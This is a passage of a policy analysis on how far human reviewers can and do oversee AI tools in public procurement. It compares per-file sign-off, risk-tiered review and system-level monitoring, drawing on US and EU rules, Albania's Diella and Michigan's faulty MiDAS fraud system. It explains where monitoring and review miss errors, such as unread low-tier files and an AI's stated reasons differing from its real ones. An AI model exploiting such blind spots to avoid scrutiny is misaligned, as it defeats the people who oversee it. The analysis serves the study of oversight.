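Article 30 covers more decisions than section 15.308 but seems to require less of the official in each one. It has no exception for small purchases or routine checks, so it would apply to an automatic rejection for a missing form. But the official does not have to make the decision afresh. An official who opens the file, confirms that the form is missing and upholds the rejection has probably made the contribution the article requires. It is harder to argue that an official contributed anything if they could have intervened but never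 opened the file. This matters for the other two positions because a buyer that reviewed only a sample of its automated rejections would leave most of them without any individual human contribution.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Under article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

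These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the Act's list of those systems does not include ordinary procurement checks. The list, in Annex III, covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A tool that checks a cleaning company's certificates or compares its price with five others falls outside these areas. A tool that scored a self-employed bidder's finances might be covered, however, because the list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. Even within the listed areas, the Act can exempt a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, provided it does not profile people. That exemption resembles Tillipman's concession about outdated clauses.

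The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on the listed uses, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. The duties would not cover most procurement checks under either date. A European bidder who wants human judgement behind a rejection will usually have to rely on national law, such as Italy's, or on the ordinary duty of public buyers to give reasons.

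### Officials have always adopted their staff's reports

The main objection is that officials have never deliberated over proposals alone. Source selection authorities rely on evaluation teams whose work they do not redo, and the law allows it. In *ATSC Aviation v. United States* (2019), the Court of Federal Claims held that the official need not duplicate the evaluation board's extensive analysis. PubKGroup's *CO Delegated Much of the Source Selection Work* describes a case in which the official did even less. The Social Security Administration was buying information technology services, and a contract specialist did most of the work on the document that justified the award. The losing bidder, Peraton, argued that the contracting officer had not exercised independent judgement. The Government Accountability Office denied the protest in December 2022 because the specialist had worked under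 the contracting officer's direction and supervision. The Public Contracting Institute's *Independent Judgment of Source Selection Authority* recommends the decision as a tutorial. It isn't obvious why a model may not draft the decision as a specialist may.

Tillipman replies that staff can be questioned. The official can ask an evaluator to clarify a judgement or to reconsider one that doesn't fit the criteria, and the evaluator can defend the judgement later if a bidder protests. Agency procedures are designed to allow this. The Department of Energy's guide lets the deciding official request briefings from the evaluation board's chair, read the proposals and draft reports, and attend the bidders' oral presentations, provided the official attends all of them. With a proprietary scoring system, the agency may have neither the contractual right nor the technical ability to find out how the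 system scored a proposal.

This reply is convincing against a tool that returns little more than a score, but weaker against one that quotes the passages it relied on and answers follow-up questions. The tool's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but people also rationalize their decisions afterwards, and the official often doesn't need to know how the tool reached its result. If it cites page 14 for the number of night supervisors, the official can read that page and form a view. The official's choice is then based on the proposal itself, and the agency can defend that choice without explaining the model.

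Citations help less with what the tool left out. George Mason University describes a hypothetical competition with twenty proposals of several hundred pages each, in which evaluators work partly from AI summaries. One losing bidder complains that its summary omitted important technical features from deep in the proposal, which could happen even if every citation in the summary were accurate. A good model might well find those features if the official asked whether the proposal contained anything else important, but the official would have to think to ask.

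A citation also can't settle how much a fact should count. Page 14 shows how many supervisors the agency would get, but the official still has to decide what they are worth. Tillipman accepts that vendors could build and license tools that meet her conditions. Her objection to such a tool would then rest mostly on whether an official with a deadline opens page 14 or signs because the reference is there. Legal argument can't settle that, but experiments on how readily people defer to automated advice offer some evidence.

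## The case for concentrating human review on high-risk files

Under tiered review, people read the riskiest files closely and the rest go ahead on the AI's result. The argument for it is that reviewers have limited attention. An official with two hundred files to sign this month is less likely to read each one closely than an official with twenty. Most files are sound, so an agency that spreads its reviewers evenly gives the few bad files the same quick look as all the others.

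Suppose an office has 1,000 files that the AI has cleared, 20 of them wrongly, and 1,000 hours to review them. If reviewers spend an hour on each file and have a catch rate of 30%, they find six of the 20 mistakes. They could instead spend eight hours on each of 125 files, with a catch rate of 80%, and leave the other 875 unread. If they picked the 125 at random, those files would contain two or three of the mistakes and the reviewers would find about two. If the 125 contained 15 of the mistakes, they would find 12. The two methods break even when

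share of all mistakes in the files people read = catch rate of a quick look ÷ catch rate of a full review

which here is 30% ÷ 80%, or 37.5%. The reviewed files are 12.5% of the total, so the sorting has to do three times better than chance. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows what the argument depends on. Tiers look better the less a quick look finds, and they can do worse than equal review if the sorting is poor.

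The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management rules to federal agencies, supports matching precautions and effort to risk. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), OMB says the precautions around an AI tool should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk". In a companion memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), it tells teams that buy AI to divide their time according to complexity and risk. Both memos apply this principle to AI tools and purchases of AI, not to the choice of which bids a contracting officer should read.

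Auditors select which files to review because they could never read them all. Brazil's comptroller general uses software called Alice to choose purchases for audit. The OECD describes a project at Brazil's Federal Court of Audit that joined 96 databases so that software could check tenders for corruption risks. The OECD is also working with Portugal's court of audit on machine learning that identifies red flags in procurement, partly to help the court allocate its staff better. But auditors often choose among files that other officials have already reviewed. When a contracting office leaves a file unread, there may be no one else who would read it before the award.

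### Ways to sort the files

Contract value is the easiest criterion to apply, and agencies already use it, as the Defense Information Systems Agency does for legal review. Value shows how much money one bad purchase could waste but not how likely a mistake is. An official who wants to avoid a $10 million threshold can split a $12 million purchase in two. A threshold can also miss errors repeated across small purchases. If an outdated clause library causes the same error in 3,000 orders of $20,000 each, the error affects $60 million of spending, but no order comes near the threshold.

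An agency could instead rank files by what the bidder stands to lose. Losing one small order usually harms a company less than a finding that it lacks integrity, which may count against it in later competitions. Ranking files this way protects bidders that the AI wrongly flags, but it does almost nothing to catch those it wrongly clears, because they lose nothing and the harm to their honest competitors doesn't appear in their files.

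A language model can also give a confidence score with each verdict, and the agency can have a person review any file that scores below a threshold such as 90%. This works only if the scores match the results, so that about 95 of every 100 verdicts given at 95% are correct. The agency can test that on files with known answers. Even if the scores pass this test, an outdated rule or a forged certificate can cause a wrong verdict with high confidence, because nothing in the model's input looks wrong.

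Known risk signs include a single bidder, nearly identical bids and a price far below the others. The OECD cites research in which algorithms detected collusion in auction data with 81% to 95% accuracy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tenders are collusive, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the collusive tenders and 90% of the honest ones. It would flag 18 collusive tenders and 98 honest ones. A flag is not enough evidence to reject a bid, but reviewers could find 18 of the 20 collusive tenders by reading 116 files instead of 1,000. The known signs come from schemes already caught, so they do not cover new ones, and suppliers who know the signs can avoid them.

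Selecting files for human review by novelty covers some of that gap. A first-time supplier, an unfamiliar kind of purchase or a clause that changed last month all fall outside the cases on which the agency tested the AI. This method misses a long-standing supplier that has started to cheat. It also makes honest newcomers wait longer for a decision than established companies do, even though many governments want more newcomers to bid.

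Since each criterion has a different blind spot, an agency might send a person any file that meets at least one of the five. The top tier then grows quickly. If 10% of files meet each criterion, independently of the others, about 41% will meet at least one. An agency that wants a small top tier has to decide which blind spots to accept.

### Passes and rejections

A bidder that passes one check moves to the next, where someone may still notice a problem, but officials have little reason to look again at a bid that has been rejected. The agency can refuse the award or end the contract if it finds that the AI wrongly cleared a supplier, although it may have lost money by then. An honest company that the AI wrongly rejects is immediately out of the competition unless it protests and wins.

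A tiered scheme should therefore send every proposed rejection to a person, whatever the contract's value or the AI's confidence. The compliance tool that Roman and colleagues tested had a precision of about 72%. If a procurement tool had the same precision, about 28 of every 100 proposed rejections would be wrong. Reviewing them adds little work for routine checks, because an official can confirm in a minute or two that a form is missing. The agency can then sort the files that passed by risk.

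This arrangement gives a busy office a reason to adjust its system to flag less, because every flag takes some review time and a pass takes none. The false clears that follow are easy to overlook. OMB's memo at least counts them among the risks of using AI, which include cases in which the AI "silently declines to take an action", according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy.

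### The high-impact category in M-25-21

M-25-21, as officials call OMB's memo on the use of AI, puts the riskiest uses of AI into a single category. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six things:

1. a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
2. their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
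3. their access to critical government resources or services
4. people's health and safety
5. the safety of the public, or infrastructure that the country depends on
6. strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

The White House (2025) described these as the uses that need "heightened due diligence", while agencies' chief AI officers promote the adoption of lower-risk AI. The Biden administration's 2024 memo had separate categories for effects on rights and on safety. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, see the merging of these categories as part of a more explicit move to regulating by risk, but find that the range of AI covered stayed largely the same. Friedler had contributed to the 2024 memo. The new memo also kept the earlier one's main sanction, under which an agency must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't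 meet the minimum practices.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices after determining in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

The Defense Department's exemption is narrower than some contractors believe. Timm, in *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, writes that the department is exempt from OMB's requirements. OMB's memo does not require the department to publish an inventory of its AI uses or list them in its AI strategy, but it exempts only the intelligence agencies, several of which are part of the department, from the minimum practices. The memo also excludes AI that is part of a national security system. An ordinary bid-checking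 tool at an Army contracting office would therefore seem to fall under the same practices as one at Veterans Affairs.

### An automatic completeness check that can disqualify a bid

Timm, a lawyer who handles bid protests, has no doubt that a tool is high-impact if evaluators rely on it to disqualify a bid for non-compliance. The rejection plainly has a binding effect on the bidder, but it is less clear that the effect is on one of the six listed interests. The chance to win an office-cleaning contract is not obviously access to a "critical" government resource, and "other programs" does not naturally include contract competitions. The memo also lists fifteen uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including hiring and benefits decisions but not contract awards. The list isn't exhaustive, so Timm may be right, but an agency could reasonably disagree, and few have applied the label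 to procurement tools.

The memo's definition of AI also excludes bots that follow only rules written by people. The memo would therefore not cover a script that rejects any bid missing a certain file, but a language model that rejected the same bid for the same reason could be high-impact.

If the completeness check is high-impact, the agency has to carry out seven practices. The memo states them in general terms, and they might apply to this tool as follows.

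| Minimum practice | What the agency might do for a completeness check |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Run the tool on old bids with known answers, including some with forms in odd places |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and likely harms; have someone outside the development team review it; have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Ongoing monitoring | Re-read some results regularly, and test again when the forms or the model change |
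| Operator training | Teach contract specialists which gaps the tool tends to miss or invent |
| Human oversight | Hold each rejection until an official confirms it |
| Remedies and appeals | Give the bidder a prompt human review, perhaps through the existing protest process |
| Feedback | Let bidders and staff report errors |

Holding each rejection for human review is one way to meet the oversight requirement, but the memo requires only oversight "suitable" for the use and a fail-safe where practicable. It also creates no rights for the public, so a company that loses its place because of an untested tool can't rely on the memo alone to get it back.

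Human review can take a tool out of the category altogether. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, gave agencies its view on AI in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports OPM's reasoning that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the work, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. For uses that stay in the category, OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* lets agencies either apply the practices or ask for a waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, and so strongly influence who gets the job, without being subject to the safeguards.

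By the same reasoning, the completeness-check tool is probably not high-impact if the contracting officer opens every bid it marks as incomplete and looks for the missing form. The agency would then no longer have to test or monitor the tool under the memo. This result is odd because the officer sees only the proposed rejections, and the agency would rely on testing and monitoring to find incomplete bids that the tool had passed.

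### The cleaning contract in three tiers

Suppose the agency buying the $2 million cleaning contract sets up three tiers. In the lowest tier, the AI's result stands and nobody opens the bid during evaluation. In the middle tier, the contract specialist checks only the point the AI raised. In the top tier, the contracting officer reads the whole bid and takes advice where necessary. The agency does not exclude any bidder until the officer has confirmed the reason.

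If the agency sorted whole purchases by value, this one might well go into the lowest tier, and the fifth bidder's consultant and the $1.2 million price would go with it. The agency therefore sorts each bid by what the AI finds in it. The second bidder's missing certification and the fourth's missing weekend price go to the middle tier, where the specialist takes a few minutes to confirm that both are missing and asks the companies to supply them. If the fourth bidder never replies, its bid goes up to the officer, who decides whether to reject it.

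The fifth and sixth bids go to the highest tier. The officer asks a lawyer about the consultant's role and asks the sixth bidder how it would pay lawful wages at the price it bid. Both inquiries together might take two days. The first and third bids pass every check and stay in the lowest tier. Whichever company wins, the officer still has to read its performance record and sign the finding that it is responsible.

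### The files that nobody reads

Now suppose the third bidder is the debarred cleaning company, re-formed under a new name two years ago, and it makes the best offer. Every lookup comes back clean, so under the scheme no officer reads the bid. The officer checks the winner's performance record before signing, but the record under the new name is also clean.

Whoever sets the sorting rules decides which files nobody reads, and that may matter more than any single award. When the same AI both checks and sorts files, one blind spot affects both tasks. If the AI misses that a bidder is debarred, for example, it clears the bid and also ranks it as low-risk. Reviewers find mistakes only in the files they open, so the lowest tier appears to have almost none. The results then seem to confirm the sorting, and a manager who is short of staff can cite them as a reason to move more files into that tier.

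Supporters of tiers can respond by proposing that reviewers check a random sample of files from the lowest tier. Neither the AI nor a manager would choose the files, and a reviewer would check each one before seeing the AI's result. If the reviewer found a file the AI had wrongly cleared, the agency would look for the same mistake in similar files and move that type of file up a tier. GSA already samples the results of its Solicitation Review Tool every month. But M-25-21 requires periodic human review only for high-impact AI, so agencies would have to sample voluntarily for tools it treats as low-risk.

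Sampling files from the lowest tier lets the agency estimate how often mistakes occur there, and the right sample size depends largely on how rare those mistakes are. But a sample is unlikely to catch any particular mistake. If the agency reads one low-tier file in twenty, the third bidder's file has a 95% chance of going unread. Even if that file is selected, a reviewer who just repeats the AI's searches will clear it again, so the sampled files need a fuller review than the AI gave them.

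## The case for fewer review layers and oversight of the system as a whole

An agency that samples its lowest tier already oversees the checking system as well as the files, because when it finds a mistake in the sample, it looks for the same mistake elsewhere. Supporters of the third position would make overseeing the system the reviewers' main job and remove some of the stages at which an official has to look at each purchase. Some think agencies no longer have the staff to review every file, some think people are bad at reviewing, and some would abolish many of the rules and approvals before anyone automates them. Hiring more reviewers would address the concern about staff, but it would not help an agency whose reviewers miss most mistakes or whose rules serve no purpose.

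### Too few reviewers

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". Having a human in the loop usually means that a person must approve an AI system's work before it takes effect. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas said cutbacks had left the department without the staff and contract support to do this. Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back.

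He was talking about AI work in general, not procurement, and he set conditions. Agents would have "minimal privileges, minimal role". They would run without a person only if the agency had a good framework for managing risk, had analysed its networks and had a buffer zone protecting them. The agency would also monitor its networks and tools continuously.

In a contracting office, minimal privileges might mean that an agent can search the supplier database, read the bids and save a draft memo, but can't send a rejection letter or sign an award. This limits the harm an agent can do by acting on its own. It does much less to prevent wrong answers, since an agent that can only read files can still wrongly clear a bid. The office would therefore have to monitor the agent's accuracy, which is harder than watching a network for odd behaviour because someone has to know the right answers.

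Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke at the same conference in favour of keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, where the adult is "still responsible for the consequences". The other speakers Will quotes did not take a clear side. An official from the National Institutes of Health described building in rules on data and spending from the start, and one from the National Nuclear Security Administration said the agency used only specific models, with continuous monitoring.

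The staff shortage is real. GSA gave staff reductions as a reason for building its catalogue checker, and Interior's bots partly fill gaps left by staff cuts. But having fewer review layers may still be unsafe, even if an agency lacks the staff for more. Monitoring also takes skilled people to design tests, read logs and work out why a tool went wrong. An office that has lost its most experienced contracting staff may have lost the people who could do this work.

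### Green's argument against relying on sign-off

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people are largely unable to do the oversight the policies assign them, a claim based on experiments with reviewers. Second, because the policies assume people can do it, a promise of human review makes a poor tool look acceptable.

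Suppose a vendor offers an agency a tool that wrongly marks one complete bid in ten as incomplete. The agency would struggle to defend using the tool without human review. Once the agency adds that a contract specialist will confirm every result, the purchase seems reasonable, and people may stop asking how many of the wrong results the specialist would notice. If a bidder later loses a contract because of the tool, both the vendor and the agency can blame the specialist. Green objects that the specialist's sign-off protects the vendor and the agency better than it protects the bidder.

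Green wants what he calls institutional oversight, rather than simply removing the person. In the first stage, an agency must justify using an algorithm in the decision at all, and show with empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. In the second, the public reviews this justification through a democratic process, and the agency can't adopt the tool without approval. How people and the tool should share the work depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. Searching the exclusion list for an identification number needs almost no discretion, so the agency would mainly have to show that the search is accurate. Deciding whether a company can clean a building for $1.2 million needs a lot of discretion, so a tool might be the wrong way to decide even if it has a good record on past prices.

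The agency could run the completeness-checking tool on old bids with known answers and publish the error rates. It could then give its specialists 100 of the tool's mistakes, mixed in with correct results, and count how many they found. If they found only 30, the agency could not present their sign-off as the main safeguard. It would have to improve the tool, change how the specialists work, or do without the tool. At present an agency can often buy a tool before running either test and assume its specialists will catch the mistakes.

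Green is therefore asking for more scrutiny than a signature on each file provides. Managers who chose the tool would face that scrutiny before the tool affects any bidder. An agency that cited him to justify dropping sign-off, but skipped both stages of his proposal, would have less oversight than before.

His proposal would be slow, however. Vendors change their models every few months, and test results for one version may not apply to the next. GSA alone lists thirteen AI uses under procurement and financial management, and there is no obvious public body to approve them one at a time. An agency could perhaps seek approval for simple tools as a class, such as scripts that match numbers against official lists, and reserve the full process for tools that can cause a bidder to lose a contract.

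If tests showed that specialists caught nearly every mistake, Green would have little reason to object to their sign-off, but Rojas still wouldn't have the staff for it. An agency short of people might find Green's two stages as hard to staff as the review they replace.

### Removing rules before automating them

Dropping a rule removes the need for both an AI system to check compliance and a person to review the system's work. Until November 2024, a cleaning company could lose a contract if its registration in the supplier database lapsed for a week between bid and award. The government then dropped the requirement for continuous registration, instead of buying a tool to watch for such lapses and paying people to check the tool.

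The FAR rewrite, which began the following spring, applies the same idea to the whole regulation. Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) traces the rewrite to Executive Order 14275, which President Trump signed on 15 April 2025. In the order, he complained that the FAR had "swelled to more than 2,000 pages". He told the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, and OMB to keep only the provisions that a statute requires or that are essential to sound purchasing.

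OMB's memo M-25-26 followed on 2 May 2025 and set out how to do it. The council first published replacement texts on a government website as "model deviations", without formal rulemaking, and agencies had 30 days to adopt each one. Formal rulemaking began on 23 June 2026 with four proposed rules, and a second round followed in September.

The cuts are modest for the $2 million cleaning contract. The officer can now clear up a point with one bidder without contacting the others, but this matters mainly in larger competitions. The contract specialist still has to work through about eighty clauses and variants, and the contracting officer still has to check the winner's record and the file's approvals before signing.

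The overhaul also removes few review layers directly. The legal reviews at the Defense Information Systems Agency and the boards at the Agriculture Department came from those agencies' own procedures, which an agency can keep or drop whatever the FAR says. One of the June proposals would strengthen a layer. A losing bidder that protests to the agency can ask for an independent review by someone above the contracting officer, if the agency offers one. Under the new text, the agency would have to give that bidder a redacted copy of the source selection decision, if there is one, and let the bidder add to its protest after reading it. Greenberg Traurig points out that bidders often struggle to meet the Government Accountability Office's demand for evidence because they have seen little of the agency's reasoning. An agency that looks at fewer files before award has more need of bidders who can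 find its mistakes afterwards, so this part of the overhaul fits the third position well.

Automation could undo the simplification, though. An official who wanted bidders to supply a new certification used to have to consider the hours that staff would spend checking it. With an AI system the extra check costs the agency almost nothing, so there is less reason to resist the new rule or to repeal an old one. The bidders still have to comply with it, and every extra check is another chance of a false flag. If the system wrongly flags an honest bidder on a share *f* of its checks, and the mistakes are independent, then over *n* checks

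chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If each check has a 1% false-flag rate, an honest bidder has a 33% chance of at least one false flag over 40 checks, 55% over 80 and 70% over 120. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in the same files, so the true figures would be lower, but they would still rise with each added check. Someone then has to resolve the flags, which uses up the time the agency saved.

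The executive order partly addresses this problem. Under it, the FAR Council is to consider letting provisions that no statute requires expire after four years unless the council renews them. Somebody would then have to defend each of those rules again to keep it, although rules that Congress imposes would not expire. Officials may add rules faster when checking takes less work, but the overhaul is too recent to test that prediction.

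Deleting a useful rule can do harm that is hard to detect. When a check wrongly clears a breach, an auditor may still find it years later, but once the rule is gone, the same conduct no longer counts as a breach. An agency that wants to simplify safely would look at what each check has caught before dropping it, but it may not have kept a record.

### What takes the place of a review layer

Suppose the agency buying the cleaning contract stops having a second official repeat the contract specialist's routine checks. The AI system now does the checks once, and the agency relies on four controls over the system.

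Oversight of the whole system needs a log of every check that records the documents the system received, the text of the rule it applied, the model version, the result and the time. The log matters most after someone discovers a mistake. If the system has been using an outdated registration rule since March, for example, the agency can use the log to list every bidder rejected under that rule and reopen those files, instead of searching all of its files.

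Oversight of the system also has to track the error rate. Staff can run the system every week on old files with known answers, and count how often a colleague, a bidder or an auditor overturns a result. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way of organising this for hospitals that would also suit a contracting office. Staff would group results by the ability a task depends on, such as summarising, instead of monitoring each task separately. In the paper's example, a hospital uses one model for three kinds of summary, and each occasionally leaves something out. Staff see that the omissions occur in documents above a certain length only when they pool the results for all three. The Veterans Affairs tool that used only the first few pages of each contract had a similar fault.

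Pooling test results helps because small counts vary a lot by chance. Say a model extracts facts from staffing plans, insurance certificates and conflict disclosures, and normally misses about four facts a month in each set of test files, but one month misses seven in each. If the misses are independent, each set would have seven or more by chance about one month in nine, so three separate teams might each ignore the increase. The pooled total is 21 misses instead of the expected 12, and a total that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

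Much of the monitoring can be automated. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a second model screen the first one's output frequently and cheaply, and that people examine the cases it flags. They warn that the second model also needs testing, and they think very high-risk uses will probably still need human oversight and task-specific monitoring. Their paper proposes the method but reports no trial of it.

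Audits after the award can examine a company more thoroughly than the automatic tests. An auditor could visit the re-formed cleaning company, find the same managers at the same address, and discover that every search by number had been useless. By then the company may have been paid for a year. The agency can end the contract and perhaps recover some of the money, but the honest bidder that came second has still lost the work.

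Finally, someone must have the power to switch the system off and should know in advance what error rate would require it. Kellogg and colleagues want a named person to be accountable for finding the cause of a fault. They also want professionals to practise important tasks regularly without AI, because a hospital whose staff have lost the skill will find it difficult to take a failing model offline. This is a problem for an agency that adopted AI because it had no reviewers. While the system is off, the agency must either stop purchases or do the checks by hand. If it can do neither, the system will probably stay on. The agency therefore needs to keep some staff who can do the checks, even though the AI was meant to save their time.

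### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI assistant called Diella would become minister for public procurement. According to Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was to assess every bid independently and objectively, and Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Taken literally, the plan would have removed human judgement from each award. Most supporters of fewer review layers would not go that far.

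The government has since described a much more ordinary arrangement. The Albanian Council of Ministers said in a statement that every step will be open to audit, including by hand, and that "the competent commission" will still make the final decision. On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's own account, people will still make the decisions, and Rama announced that work on the new electronic procurement system was ready to start. Kokonozi (2026), in *Rama*, covers the same plans under a headline about procurement getting its own administration, so Albania seems to be organising specialist staff as well as software.

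More than a year after the appointment, Diella is not deciding tenders, and it is unclear when AI will enter the process. Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives the economy minister's target as autumn of the following year, but the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, from October 2026, gives a start within the autumn. There are no results from which to judge the system's accuracy.

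Bidders now collect certificates from various offices and submit them. In the planned system, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, Diella would gather the data from more than 40 public registers. This would simplify bidding without changing the requirements, and officials would no longer have paperwork to tamper with. But a wrong entry in one register could affect every tender a company enters until somebody corrects the entry.

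Legal authority is not the main obstacle to using AI in Albanian procurement, since the European Movement in Albania dates the legal basis to a law that took effect in March 2024. But Brojka (2026) argues in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* that the country's ambition has outpaced the legal, institutional and technical foundations it would need to use AI safely.

A further problem is that the agency that built Diella, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), has faced a corruption investigation. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that in December 2025 anti-corruption investigators obtained security measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors accuse senior agency officials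 of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. In August 2026 the investigation was still open and prosecutors had not indicted anyone. The tenders in question did not include Diella's development.

Even so, the case exposes a weak point in system-level oversight. A corrupt official who reviews bids one at a time can usually affect only the files that reach them, but whoever controls the software could affect every file, and perhaps the logs too. A promise that every step will be auditable offers much more protection if auditors can get the records without going through the agency that runs the system.

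### Michigan's benefit-fraud system

The main objection to fewer review layers is that a system can go badly wrong for a long time before anybody stops it. This happened with unemployment benefits in the US state of Michigan. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, to detect fraud by claimants. Until August 2015 MiDAS could find people guilty of fraud with no human involvement. The penalty was four times the amount in dispute, and the agency collected it by taking wages and tax refunds.

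Over that period MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of these cases and found the system had been wrong in 93% of those it checked. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint from the Detroit Free Press, reports that about 20,000 people were falsely accused.

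Staff had some involvement in roughly 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). This rate is interim, because about half the cases had not yet been re-examined.

Human involvement may be part of the reason the error rate was half as high in cases that staff handled, but nobody assigned cases to staff at random, and the cases that reached them may have been different to begin with. A reversal also does not always mean that the claimant was innocent. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that they must have worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method, and the agency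 then reversed such cases unless the employer could supply weekly figures.

That one method accounts for about a third of the staffed cases the agency re-examined. An employee checking the arithmetic in each file would have found no errors in it, because the fault was in the method. This supports the third position to some extent, since someone looking across hundreds of files is more likely to question a method than someone working through them one by one.

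The fully automatic cases had other faults. Records suggest that the agency lost or corrupted data when it moved from its old mainframe, and MiDAS could not read documents that staff had scanned into a separate system. It therefore issued accusations without using evidence that people had already sent in. In one case the agency's representative conceded at the hearing that the claimant had truthfully reported quitting a job. The same faults at first helped one man, whom MiDAS kept paying even though he had not registered for work as required. The agency later accused him of fraud for taking the money.

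Administrative law judges, who hear appeals against the agency, saw the problem early. On 29 April 2014 one of them blamed a false finding of fraud on "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". In July another wrote that the system could not read the information it needed, and two consultants' reports that year mentioned trouble with converted data or scanned documents. The agency did not stop the automatic decisions until 7 August 2015, more than 15 months after the April ruling. If the false accusations came at a steady pace, stopping at the end of April 2014 would have prevented close to 14,000 of the 20,000.

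MiDAS is a poor test of what supporters of system-level oversight propose, because Michigan removed the human decision without putting working controls in its place. A monthly count of successful appeals would have given the agency grounds to stop the system within the first year. But the agency kept it running despite having the power to stop it and warnings from judges. A threshold that obliged a named official to switch the system off would have made those warnings harder to ignore. The agency eventually returned fraud findings to trained staff while keeping MiDAS. *UIA Director Dale's letter to the OAG* (Julia Dale, 2023) describes work that began in 2022 on a $78 million replacement.

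A contracting office would get weaker warnings than Michigan did. People facing a fraud penalty and the loss of their wages have a strong reason to appeal, and thousands of similar cases make a pattern visible. A small company that loses one contract may not know it has anything to appeal, and no one appeals when the system misses a breach. The office would have to find most of the mistakes itself, by planting known breaches in its test files and seeing whether the system catches them.

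## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Supporters of the three positions disagree first about the catch rate, the share of the AI's mistakes that a human reviewer finds. The value of having a reviewer sign each file depends largely on this rate. In experiments, people have caught most of the simple mistakes they could check on the page but missed most errors that depended on understanding a rule. Wrong suggestions have also led people to get answers wrong that they would have got right alone. Professionals doing their own work were more careful in several studies, though not in all.

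### Wrong flags and missing warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss problems it does not flag. An official who rejects an honest bidder because the AI confused it with a debarred company makes an error of commission by following wrong advice. An official who signs an award to a debarred company because the AI raised no alert makes an error of omission. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, and note that the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

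A false clear is harder to catch when the AI omits a fact than when it misstates one. Suppose the AI reports that the third cleaning bidder has $5 million of insurance cover and cites page 12, which gives the amount as $500,000. An official who opens the page will probably see the mistake. But if the AI never mentions the fifth bidder's consultant, nothing prompts the official to look.

Omission is also harder to study. Most recent experiments show people a definite answer from a machine, which is sometimes wrong, and count how often they accept it. Their results apply fairly directly to false flags and to false clears of the insurance kind, but probably overstate how many false clears of the consultant kind an official would notice. An older laboratory experiment, described in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested missing alerts. Some participants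 in a simulated flight task had an aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, they missed it more often than people who had no aid.

### Why people accept a routine result

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the usual explanation for missed errors, which comes from a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military. People have limited attention, and they spend less of it on checking when a machine gives them an answer, especially if they have a lot else to do. For example, a contract specialist with forty files due by Friday may accept "registration current" beside a bidder's name without checking it, because that line has been right in every file this year.

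That is often a sensible decision, which makes the habit difficult to train away. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, sets out the logic in a formal model. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, and a full check costs *C* but always reveals the right answer. If the AI is right with probability *P*, the reviewer checks only when

1 − *C* > *P*

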